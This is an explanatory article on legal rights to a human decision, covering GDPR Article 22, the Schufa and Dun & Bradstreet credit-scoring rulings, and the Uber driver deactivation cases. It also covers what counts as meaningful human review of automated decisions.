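# Legal rights to a human decision and whether they keep people in control of automated institutions

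## What a right to a human decision is and where it comes from

A right to a human decision is a legal entitlement to have a person, and not only a machine, make important decisions about one's life, such as whether one gets a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied to companies and many public bodies since May 2018. France had already passed a version into law in 1978. Related rules now cover AI systems, government offices and courts.

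In a typical dispute, a customer of Deutsche Kreditbank, a German bank, applied for a credit card. The bank's automated process rejected the application even though the customer had a good credit history and a high income, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. When the customer asked why, the bank refused to give comprehensible reasons, according to the city of Berlin's notice *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. Berlin's data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR, fined the bank €300,000 in 2023 for failing to explain the decision. What else such a customer can demand depends on which of four kinds of rule is in force.

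### Four kinds of rule

Some laws ban decisions by machine alone. The duty to comply falls on the organisation that makes the decision. The GDPR calls this organisation the controller, meaning the body that determines why and how to process personal data. Before a bank refuses anyone, for example, it must put a person into the process or stop using it.

Other laws allow automated decisions and give the person a right to human review afterwards. A bank, for example, need not have anyone look at a customer's file until the customer asks. Such a rule does not help people who never learn that software refused them, or who lack the time to write and complain.

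A duty to make a system overseeable applies to the system as a whole, not to any particular decision. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes this duty for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists as needing special safeguards, including hiring, credit and the administration of justice. Under the Act, human oversight means that assigned people can understand, monitor, override and stop the system. The provider, which develops the system, must make this possible before selling it, and the deployer, which uses the system, must assign people to oversee it while it runs. A bank could in principle meet this duty without anyone opening our customer's file.

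Finally, a law may reserve a decision for an office-holder, for example by requiring a judge to pass the sentence or an official to issue the order. The duty binds that person at the moment of deciding. These decisions belong to courts and government offices, so reserving them does not help someone whom a bank has turned down.

People take some part in every automated decision, since they choose the data, write the program and set the threshold, so it would make little sense for these rules to require only that. For this reason, the legal scholar Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that claims to a human decision are about when people are involved. A ban on automated decisions requires human involvement before the outcome, while a right to review provides it afterwards.

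### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Governments automated decisions about people before any legislature restricted the practice. Norway used software to calculate housing benefits as early as 1972, according to Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020). France legislated six years later with its data law of 6 January 1978, which Parliament had passed in December as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). The law opened with the principle that computing must serve every citizen. Article 2 limited decisions that involved judging someone's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all, while officials and companies could use a profile but not as the sole basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

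The word "sole" in the rule for officials and companies has shaped the law ever since. Under that wording, a decision can rely heavily on a machine's assessment as long as something else, in practice a person, also influences it.

Few countries followed France. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) names only Portugal, in 1991, and Spain, in 1992, before the EU adopted a directive on data protection in 1995. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, first proposed that directive in 1990. The proposal used nearly the same words as the French right but dropped the special rule for courts. It covered any "administrative or private decision" about a person's conduct based solely on an automated profile. A second draft, in 1992, narrowed the right to decisions that adversely affect the person. The Commission gave the example of a bank, which could let a scoring program approve loan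 applicants unaided. If the score was negative, the bank had to protect the applicant, for instance by withholding its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

The final text, Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 24 October 1995, no longer contained the word "adversely". It covered decisions with legal or significant effects if they were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Member states had to write their own laws to implement the directive, and those laws differed. Belgium prohibited such decisions. British law, as reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, let people object in advance by written notice. If a person had not sent a notice, the organisation could automate the decision but had to tell them as soon as was reasonably practicable.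 Bygrave counted four conditions that all had to hold for Article 15 to apply, and compared the right it gave with a house of cards.

The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), replaced the directive. Unlike a directive, it binds organisations without the need for national legislation, and Huq points to the large fines behind it. Article 22 carries Article 15 forward with some changes. The processing no longer has to aim at evaluating personal aspects, and the text mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, as one example. Explicit consent became a further ground for allowing automated decisions. The GDPR also includes human intervention among the minimum safeguards, whereas the directive gave the chance for people to put their point of view as its example of a safeguard.

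The wording of Article 22 may change. Britain replaced its own version in February 2026 (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026), and in October EU governments agreed on a position for negotiating amendments to the GDPR (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026).

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to" decisions that meet three conditions. We can test these conditions on the example of a refused credit card.

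The right applies only if there is a decision, and the bank's refusal is clearly one. It is harder to say what counts as the decision when a bank relies on a score that another company computed, a question that reached the EU's highest court in a case about the German credit agency Schufa.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The main guidance on this condition is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party was the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines. They compare two people who apply for a loan online. In the first case, software produces a profile and a human then decides whether to lend, which Article 22 does not restrict. In the second, an algorithm makes the decision and sends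 it to the applicant without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human, so the decision is solely automated. A lender cannot avoid the rule by employing a clerk who routinely confirms the score. In the Working Party's view, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. Together with enough time for the review, these conditions make human involvement meaningful.

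The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing someone entry to a country are legal effects. Refusing a credit card application doesn't change the customer's legal rights, so it qualifies only if it affects the customer "similarly significantly". Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Working Party thought most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but it made an exception for cases such as repeated advertisements for high-interest loans aimed at people in financial difficulty.

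The credit card example meets all three conditions if nobody at the bank weighed the application. The Working Party and Huq differ on whether the customer then has to invoke the right. The Working Party treats Article 22 as a prohibition that binds the bank even if the customer does nothing, while Huq describes it as an opt-out.

The bank's lawyers would turn next to the second paragraph, which contains three exceptions.

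- **Contract.** The bank may automate the decision if that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer. "Necessary" is a demanding word. If the bank has another effective method that intrudes less on privacy, the exception fails. Volume can count in the bank's favour, however: the Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist.
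- **Authorising law.** EU or national law may permit the decision, if the same law lays down safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the prevention of fraud and tax evasion.
- **Explicit consent.** The customer may have agreed to an automated decision, expressly and beforehand.

If no exception applies, the bank may not decide this way. If the bank relies on contract or consent, the third paragraph of Article 22 gives the customer a right of review instead of a ban. Article 22 thus combines two of the four kinds of rule, and a customer whose bank has a good argument for the contract exception gets only the weaker one, the right of review.

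Under that third paragraph, the customer can at least obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. The customer might, for example, send payslips that the program never took into account. The reviewer must be someone who can change the decision, and should thoroughly assess the whole file, including anything the customer has added. But the reviewer does not have to reach a different answer, so the customer may still be refused the card. Bygrave had made the same point about the 1995 directive, under which an organisation that received an objection had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them.

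Contesting a refusal is hard without knowing the reasons, so neighbouring articles of the GDPR require the controller to disclose that it makes solely automated decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. In the Working Party's example, a lender that has rejected someone on a credit score names the main things it considered (the answers on the form, past arrears, public records of fraud and insolvency) and says whom to contact for a reconsideration. According to Rijo, the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. The Berlin bank failed in this duty, as did a Hamburg financial company that automated its decisions on credit card applications and was fined in 2025. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority,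 stresses that applicants who ask must receive meaningful information about the logic. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) reports that the company was fined €492,000 even though the authority gave it considerable credit for cooperating.

The fourth paragraph concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. If the scoring program had used the customer's medical records, the contract exception would not be enough by itself. The bank would also need suitable safeguards and either the customer's explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that permits that use for reasons of substantial public interest.

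### The purposes claimed for such rules

Lawmakers and scholars have defended these rules on five main grounds. The first is dignity, meaning that a person should not become the "mere object" of a machine's decision, as Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* puts it. The second is attention to the individual case. Profiling means judging people by the behaviour of others who resemble them, as when a card company cuts a customer's limit because of how the neighbours repay their debts. The third is accountability. The Commission warned in 1992 that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", which tempts officials and managers to abdicate their own responsibility. The fourth and most practical ground is error correction. Huq gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance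 because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, a mistake that surfaced only when one person checked. The fifth and broadest is human control of institutions. The Commission argued in 1990 that people lose the capacity to influence powerful public and private bodies if those bodies base decisions solely on a person's "data shadow".

These grounds do not all support the same rule. Reviewing a decision afterwards can correct a mistake, but it does less for dignity if, as Bygrave suggests, being judged by a machine may itself be the injury. A right that people use to challenge individual refusals may give them little influence over how a bank or a ministry decides in general. Huq goes further and finds that none of the usual grounds justifies a general right to a human decision.

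## The Schufa ruling on when a score counts as a decision

Many lenders rely partly on a credit agency to judge applicants. The agency uses data on people's debts and payments to calculate a score that estimates how likely each person is to pay. If the score is too low, the lender refuses the application, and an applicant who asks why may find that neither company admits to having made an automated decision. The agency says it only supplied a number, and the lender refers the applicant to the agency, which alone knows how it calculated that number. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this organised irresponsibility and says it has been the core problem with the German credit agency Schufa for decades.

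Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are fully automated and have a significant effect on someone. The agency fully automates its scoring but leaves the decision to refuse someone to the lender, where an employee may look at the score before the letter goes out. If each company is judged separately, Article 22 may cover neither.

The leading case on this problem is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), usually known as the Schufa ruling, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided on 7 December 2023. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

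### A refused loan

A lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ after Schufa sent it negative information about her. OQ asked Schufa what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined how it predicts people's behaviour from that of similar people. It would not disclose which facts it had used or how much weight each one carried, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

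OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, finding no proof that Schufa had broken the German rules on scoring, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court suspected that Schufa's position left a gap in the law. In October 2021 it asked the CJEU whether an agency makes a solely automated decision when it automatically calculates a person's ability to repay a loan and the lender "draws strongly" on the result in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

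Schufa argued that the CJEU should not answer the question, because a court could check only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly and because Schufa had erased the disputed score. The CJEU rejected both arguments and held that courts must fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint.

### How the Court reached its answer

The Court answered yes, after considering the three conditions of Article 22 in order. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under Recital 71 it "may include a measure", and the Court found the concept broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The Court readily found the second condition met, since Schufa's software produces the score from personal data without human involvement.

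To assess the third condition, a significant effect, the CJEU looked at what lenders do with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that the score plays "a determining role" in such circumstances, so calculating it already affects the applicant significantly.

This reasoning combines the conduct of two companies, because the agency automates the scoring and the applicant feels the effect through the lender's decision. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee handles the application. Whether it does depends on how heavily that employee, or the bank's software, relies on the score.

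Schufa's reading treated the score as preparation and only the lender's refusal as a decision. The Court rejected this reading because it would leave a gap in protection and encourage companies to get around the rule. The agency would escape Article 22's limits on automated decisions. The applicant would also lose the explanation that the GDPR promises. The agency would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the lender generally could not give one because it does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

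The CJEU agreed with the Working Party, and not with Huq, that people don't have to invoke Article 22 for it to protect them. The article lays down a "prohibition in principle", which a company can breach even if the person concerned never objects. This matters a great deal for credit scores, because agencies score people who have never dealt with them and may not know that the agency has a file on them.

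If lenders draw strongly on a score, the agency may calculate it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, which are contract, consent and an authorising law. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible legal basis for Schufa's scoring, section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. That section required agencies to use data that were demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and it forbade scores computed from addresses alone. But it regulated the use of scores, not their calculation, so the court seriously doubted that it was an adequate basis. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court but warned that without a valid law, Schufa would automatically be in breach of Article 22's prohibition.

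The ruling also set terms for any law meant to authorise scoring. Such a law must make agencies reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and it must give people at least the same right of review that they have under the contract and consent exceptions. A national parliament may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and consumers. Germany has since adopted a new provision on scoring, which according to Hubrig was due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

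### How strong is "strongly", and who has to prove it

The CJEU did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. A bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether a bank does so if it combines the score with the applicant's salary and its own records, or looks at the score only in borderline cases. A German court took a fairly generous view in *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025). The court considered it enough that the score was an essential criterion for lenders, even if other reasons contributed to the decision.

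Proof was the bigger obstacle for applicants. A person refused by a bank cannot see the bank's internal files, so they can hardly show what role the score played. Several German appeal courts, including those in Munich, Stuttgart and Hamm, nevertheless set strict standards of proof. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), departed from those standards in four cases against Schufa on 21 October 2026.

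Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one of these cases. In October 2023 Schufa sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had passed to companies about him in the previous twelve months. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% in reports to the same bank, and the letter included no explanation for the variation. The man sued for an explanation of how Schufa had calculated the scores. He lost in Chemnitz and partly won on appeal in Dresden, and Schufa then took the case to the BGH.

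The burden of proof remains with the applicant, but the BGH made it much easier to meet. The applicant only has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. Courts then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. Hubrig compares the rule to assuming a connection between lightning and the thunder that closely follows it. The BGH based the presumption on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. A stricter standard could make the right useless, because the dispute involves three parties and none of them has all the information.

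Schufa nonetheless won the appeal. The BGH held that the Dresden court was wrong to treat as irrelevant whether the scores had actually harmed the man. A person can demand an explanation of the calculation only if a company relied heavily on the score when it decided about a contract. The man's letter also contained a "base score" of 20.22%, which Schufa said it calculated solely for his information. If that is true, he has no right to an explanation of it. All four cases went back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026), and Schufa owes no additional information for now (Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026).

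Hubrig objects that people must now suffer a disadvantage before they can find out how the agency weighs their data, which turns a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. People can still ask at any time what data an agency holds about them and have mistakes corrected, but the criticism is fair when it comes to the weighting. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage can't use this right to find out beforehand whether frequent moves will count against them, and a citizen can't use it to find out whether the whole method is reasonable. The BGH's reading does more to help people correct individual errors than to give them control over institutions.

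### What the agency must explain

An applicant who can prove that a score was decisive still needs to know what to argue against. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. But when she asked the agency for information, it gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

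The agency told CK that her rating was excellent, so its answer gave her nothing to correct and no basis for contesting the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself sufficiently. The agency sent nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court.

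The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to hand over. This included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check that this information was true. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

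In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the main purpose of giving people information about an automated decision is to let them state their view on it and challenge it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. The court therefore found that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case.

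To satisfy this right, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to see which of their data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because ordinary people could not make sense of it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. For instance, an agency could tell an applicant that the application would have succeeded with one fewer unpaid bill on file, and the applicant could then check whether the bill existed. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the rating it had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

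A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must disclose the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

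The Wiesbaden court applied these principles when OQ's case returned to it. On 19 November 2025 it ruled that Schufa had not adequately explained a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. General information was not enough, and Schufa had to explain which procedures and principles it had applied in the individual case, according to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland. The court ordered the Hessian commissioner to take action against Schufa but let the commissioner choose how.

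Pfitzer reports that under the BGH's more specific rulings of October 2026, an agency whose score was decisive may not simply list types of data with ratings from "++" to "–". It has to explain how it arrives at those ratings and how it weights the types of data against each other, and it must address obvious puzzles such as large differences between scores. However, the BGH held that the GDPR gives no right to information about the scoring model's scientific quality, including how reliable it is. An applicant can therefore use the explanation to show that an agency had the wrong facts, but will rarely find in it the evidence needed to show that the model predicts badly.

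These rights have also been slow to produce results. Seven years passed between OQ's complaint and the order to the commissioner. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports another Austrian case, in which a complaint from December 2018 led to a ruling against a credit agency in May 2025. An explanation that comes so late may still help with future applications, but it is unlikely to help with the loan or phone contract that started the dispute.

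### An energy contract refused within a minute

The most revealing application of the Schufa ruling so far is a decision by Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), because it had to judge both companies in the chain. A man had hired a service to find him electricity and gas contracts, and in October 2023 it applied on his behalf to an energy supplier that trades as Unsere Wasserkraft. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him for poor creditworthiness.

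In between, the supplier's software had queried the credit agency KSV1870. By the man's account, the agency returned a risk score of 403. A letter from the supplier indicated that the company automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more. When the man later complained to KSV1870, it checked the score manually and gave him a better one.

Both companies denied that Article 22 applied. The supplier argued that he had suffered no significant effect because he soon found another contract. The authority replied that he had spent time and money to end up with a worse deal, and that household energy is a basic need. KSV1870 argued that it had only made a recommendation and that it had calculated the score before the CJEU's judgment. Its first argument failed because the score had been the main criterion for the refusal, if not the only one, and its second because the CJEU's interpretations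 of EU law normally apply to earlier events as well.

Both companies had therefore made solely automated decisions. KSV1870's decision was unlawful because it had no contract with the man and no consent from him, and no Austrian law authorised its scoring. The authority forbade it to calculate scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consented. The supplier, however, could rely on the exception for contracts because the authority found its automatic refusals necessary. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority calculated that if an employee spent half an hour on each, even the lower figure would mean 3,000 hours of work, or about 18 full-time posts, which it considered economically unreasonable.

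The calculation is questionable because it assumes that staff would check every application. The European Commission suggested in 1992 that people study only the cases that the software would reject. If the supplier rejected one applicant in ten, this would take 300 hours a month, or fewer than two posts. An authority that asks whether a company could review all its decisions by hand will nearly always conclude that it could not, so any company with enough customers could use the contract exception.

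The supplier still had to offer human review afterwards, and the authority found that it had done so. After the man protested, the supplier offered him a less favourable tariff in January 2024. By then he had signed with a competitor. He argued that a safeguard that starts only after the refusal comes too late. The authority answered that nobody would ask for a review of a favourable decision, so the right could only apply afterwards. But it found that both companies had broken their duties to inform him, and gave them four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

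The privacy organisation noyb, which represented the man, celebrated the outcome in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025). It was a success for him, but the ban on scoring covers only him. The supplier may also keep refusing applicants automatically, provided that it tells them so and lets them complain.

### The agencies' objection and the lenders' options

Credit agencies argue that the CJEU has put responsibility in the wrong place. An agency does not know what cut-off a lender uses or what else the lender considers, so it cannot tell whether its score is ordinary information or a prohibited decision. The answer may differ for the same score depending on whether a bank or an energy supplier requests it. According to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*, KSV1870 also disputes the ruling's factual premise, saying that its probabilities have no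 significant influence on what its customers decide.

The objection has some force, since it is hard to plan for legal duties that depend on someone else's conduct. But agencies can find out how lenders use their scores more easily than applicants can, because they have contracts with the lenders. KSV1870's contracts already require its customers to guarantee that they comply with data protection law and to indemnify the agency. A similar clause could require them to disclose how they use the score. A refusal that arrives within a minute of the application leaves little room for anything but the score to have influenced it. Schufa's side had also pointed out that German law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The BGH was not persuaded, since such a duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

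The ruling may extend well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. If an employer buys a ranking of job applicants from a software company and interviews only those at the top, the same reasoning would make the ranking itself a decision.

Lenders can change how they use the score. The credit agency CRIF has told its Austrian customers that their obligations depend on whether they make significant use of a score or also apply other scores or decision rules, "including manual intervention". A lender that combines several automated scores may weaken the argument against any one agency, but its own refusal is still solely automated. The lender then needs its own exception, and the Austrian case shows that it may well have one.

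Adding a reviewer has a more far-reaching effect. If an employee really weighs each application and treats the score as one piece of evidence, the lender no longer draws strongly on it. The prohibition then applies to neither company, and the applicant also loses the special right to an explanation of the score. Article 22 is meant to have this result. If the employee only confirms what the score implies, the score still legally counts as the decision, but the refusal letter looks the same either way. The BGH's presumption helps the applicant because the agency has to show that the score was not decisive, but the evidence of what the reviewer did is in the lender's files.

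## The Uber drivers and when a human reviewer counts

A company accused of leaving a decision to software can answer that its staff checked the result. Uber gave this answer to four drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. An Amsterdam court accepted it in 2021, but an appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers in 2023. Both courts heard much the same description of how Uber's staff worked, but the appeal judges wanted more proof that it was accurate.

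### The drivers in court

Drivers find passengers through Uber's app, so they can no longer earn money from it if Uber deactivates their accounts. Uber sent each of the four drivers a message saying that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. With support from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, the drivers argued that software alone had made these decisions, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

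Uber replied that the software only flagged cases, which a specialised risk team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 11 March 2021, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court relied on Uber's explanation to conclude that there had been meaningful human involvement. Uber did have to give two of the drivers access to the data behind the accusations, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

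The same court ruled against ride-hailing companies in two other cases around that time, but neither case tested Uber's account of its reviewers. It ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers, but Uber had not appeared to defend itself. It also required Ola, a rival of Uber, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

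The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided their case together with two others about drivers' access to data held by Uber and Ola. It found that Uber had not shown that its risk team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions about three of the drivers therefore counted as solely automated.

### What was missing from Uber's evidence

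*Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's ERAF software, which applied dozens of rules to detect fraud. One pattern it checked for was a driver cancelling many rides within a short time. Uber's protocols required staff to examine other facts as well before they confirmed or ruled out fraud, but the appeal court found very little evidence that they had done so for these drivers.

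Uber's own privacy statement counted against it. Biber (2024) points out in *Between Humans and Machines* that Uber had told users in the statement that it made an "automated decision" when it deactivated people identified as fraudsters. The messages to the three drivers also mentioned no specific conduct. An investigator who had studied a driver's trips could presumably have named the ones that looked fraudulent.

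The court also noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its investigators in Kraków, Poland, had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent.

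The fourth driver's case was different because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and its message described the behaviour it objected to. Nobody disputed Uber's statement about the interview, and the court thought it made actual human involvement sufficiently plausible.

None of this proves that the staff in Kraków neglected their work. Two employees could study a driver's trips carefully and still send a badly written message, and an employee in Poland can read a London trip record as well as anyone. The interview is not conclusive either, since an interviewer may have no power to change the outcome. But Uber had the work records, training files and numbers, while the drivers had only the messages. If courts accepted a company's description of its procedure without such evidence, any company could avoid Article 22 by writing a good protocol.

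Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which it said included meaningful human review. It stressed that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

The finding on human involvement also determined who was entitled to an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. Uber therefore had to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each carried. The driver whom Uber had interviewed could not use this right.

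Metikoš criticises the limit because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, granting a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated. The criticism is persuasive for drivers, because a driver whose reviewer relied heavily on a fraud score has as much reason to see how the score was calculated as a driver who had no reviewer.

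Even the drivers who won had trouble getting their explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling for two drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union, Uber had sent only more information about its human review, which the appeal court had found to be symbolic. It also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. By then it owed the drivers €584,000, or €4,000 for each of 146 days of delay.

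### The fine of August 2026

In 2020, while the four drivers were suing in Amsterdam, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 171 Uber drivers in France. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the case. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000.

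The fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, which included taking detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The systems also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, either temporarily or permanently. The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, a separate breach of the GDPR. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

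PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which was roughly €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, so the AP imposed a little under half the maximum. The fine equals 72% of the €1.15 billion in GDPR fines that data protection authorities across the European Economic Area imposed in all of 2025. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring users' data to the United States.

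Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without a human review. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also considers the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. No court had given a final decision by 8 October 2026.

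The number 126 covers one year and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total, so it is hard to judge how many people the practice affected. The two sides disagree about the facts of permanent deactivation for low ratings, and Uber's records should help to settle the dispute.

On suspected fraud they seem to disagree mainly about timing. A platform has good reason to act quickly if a driver may be cheating passengers, because waiting for a reviewer could mean more inflated fares. But a suspended driver loses income immediately, and a review that clears the driver a week later does not bring back that week's earnings. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. If the courts agree, a platform will need reviewers available whenever its fraud software is running, unless an exception in Article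 22 applies.

The fine does little to clarify how good a review has to be, because the AP found that there was no reviewer at all. That makes the legal question easier than in the Amsterdam litigation, where Uber had reviewers and the dispute was about what they did.

### Five parts of meaningful involvement

In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) opened a consultation to turn the Working Party's 2017 conditions for a meaningful review into practical advice. It published the guidance in July and introduced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance consists largely of examples and questions an organisation should ask about its people, technology, process and governance. Together with the Amsterdam rulings, this work suggests a five-part test.

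The reviewer must have **authority** to reject the software's result. An organisation may grant this power in a job description but discourage its use, for example by requiring a manager's signature for every reinstatement but not for deactivations. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the consultation replies, reports one respondent's suggestion to write down what reviewers can do when they doubt a result.

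**Competence** means understanding both the subject and the software. Someone who reviews cancelled rides should know the ordinary reasons drivers cancel and what makes the software raise a flag. The appeal court was making this point when it remarked that the qualifications of Uber's staff were unknown. Some respondents went further and argued that human involvement cannot be meaningful if nobody can explain the algorithm in terms people understand. This seems too strict as a general rule, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a fraud model may still establish from the trip record and the driver's account that no fraud took place.

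The reviewer also needs **information** that the software did not select. Respondents pointed out that people tend to concentrate on what is on the screen and forget what is missing. A driver may have cancelled five rides because of a flat tyre, and the reviewer will learn this only from the driver. Respondents also wanted reviewers to be able to correct wrong data, and some thought the software should not present a finished decision at all.

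**Time** is the easiest part to measure. The AP warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a review.

The last part is **actual use** of the power. In its 2025 draft, the AP argued that reviewers must overrule the algorithm when warranted, according to PPC Land. Actual use is harder to prove than the other four parts. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is only partly useful as evidence, because a rate near zero could mean either that the software is almost always right or that reviewers approve whatever it recommends.

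To tell the difference, someone has to recheck a sample of the cases. Respondents proposed giving reviewers mixed results and control questions to keep the work from becoming routine. A company could also include accounts it knows are innocent and count how many the reviewer clears. If it keeps the results, it will have the kind of evidence Uber lacked in 2023.

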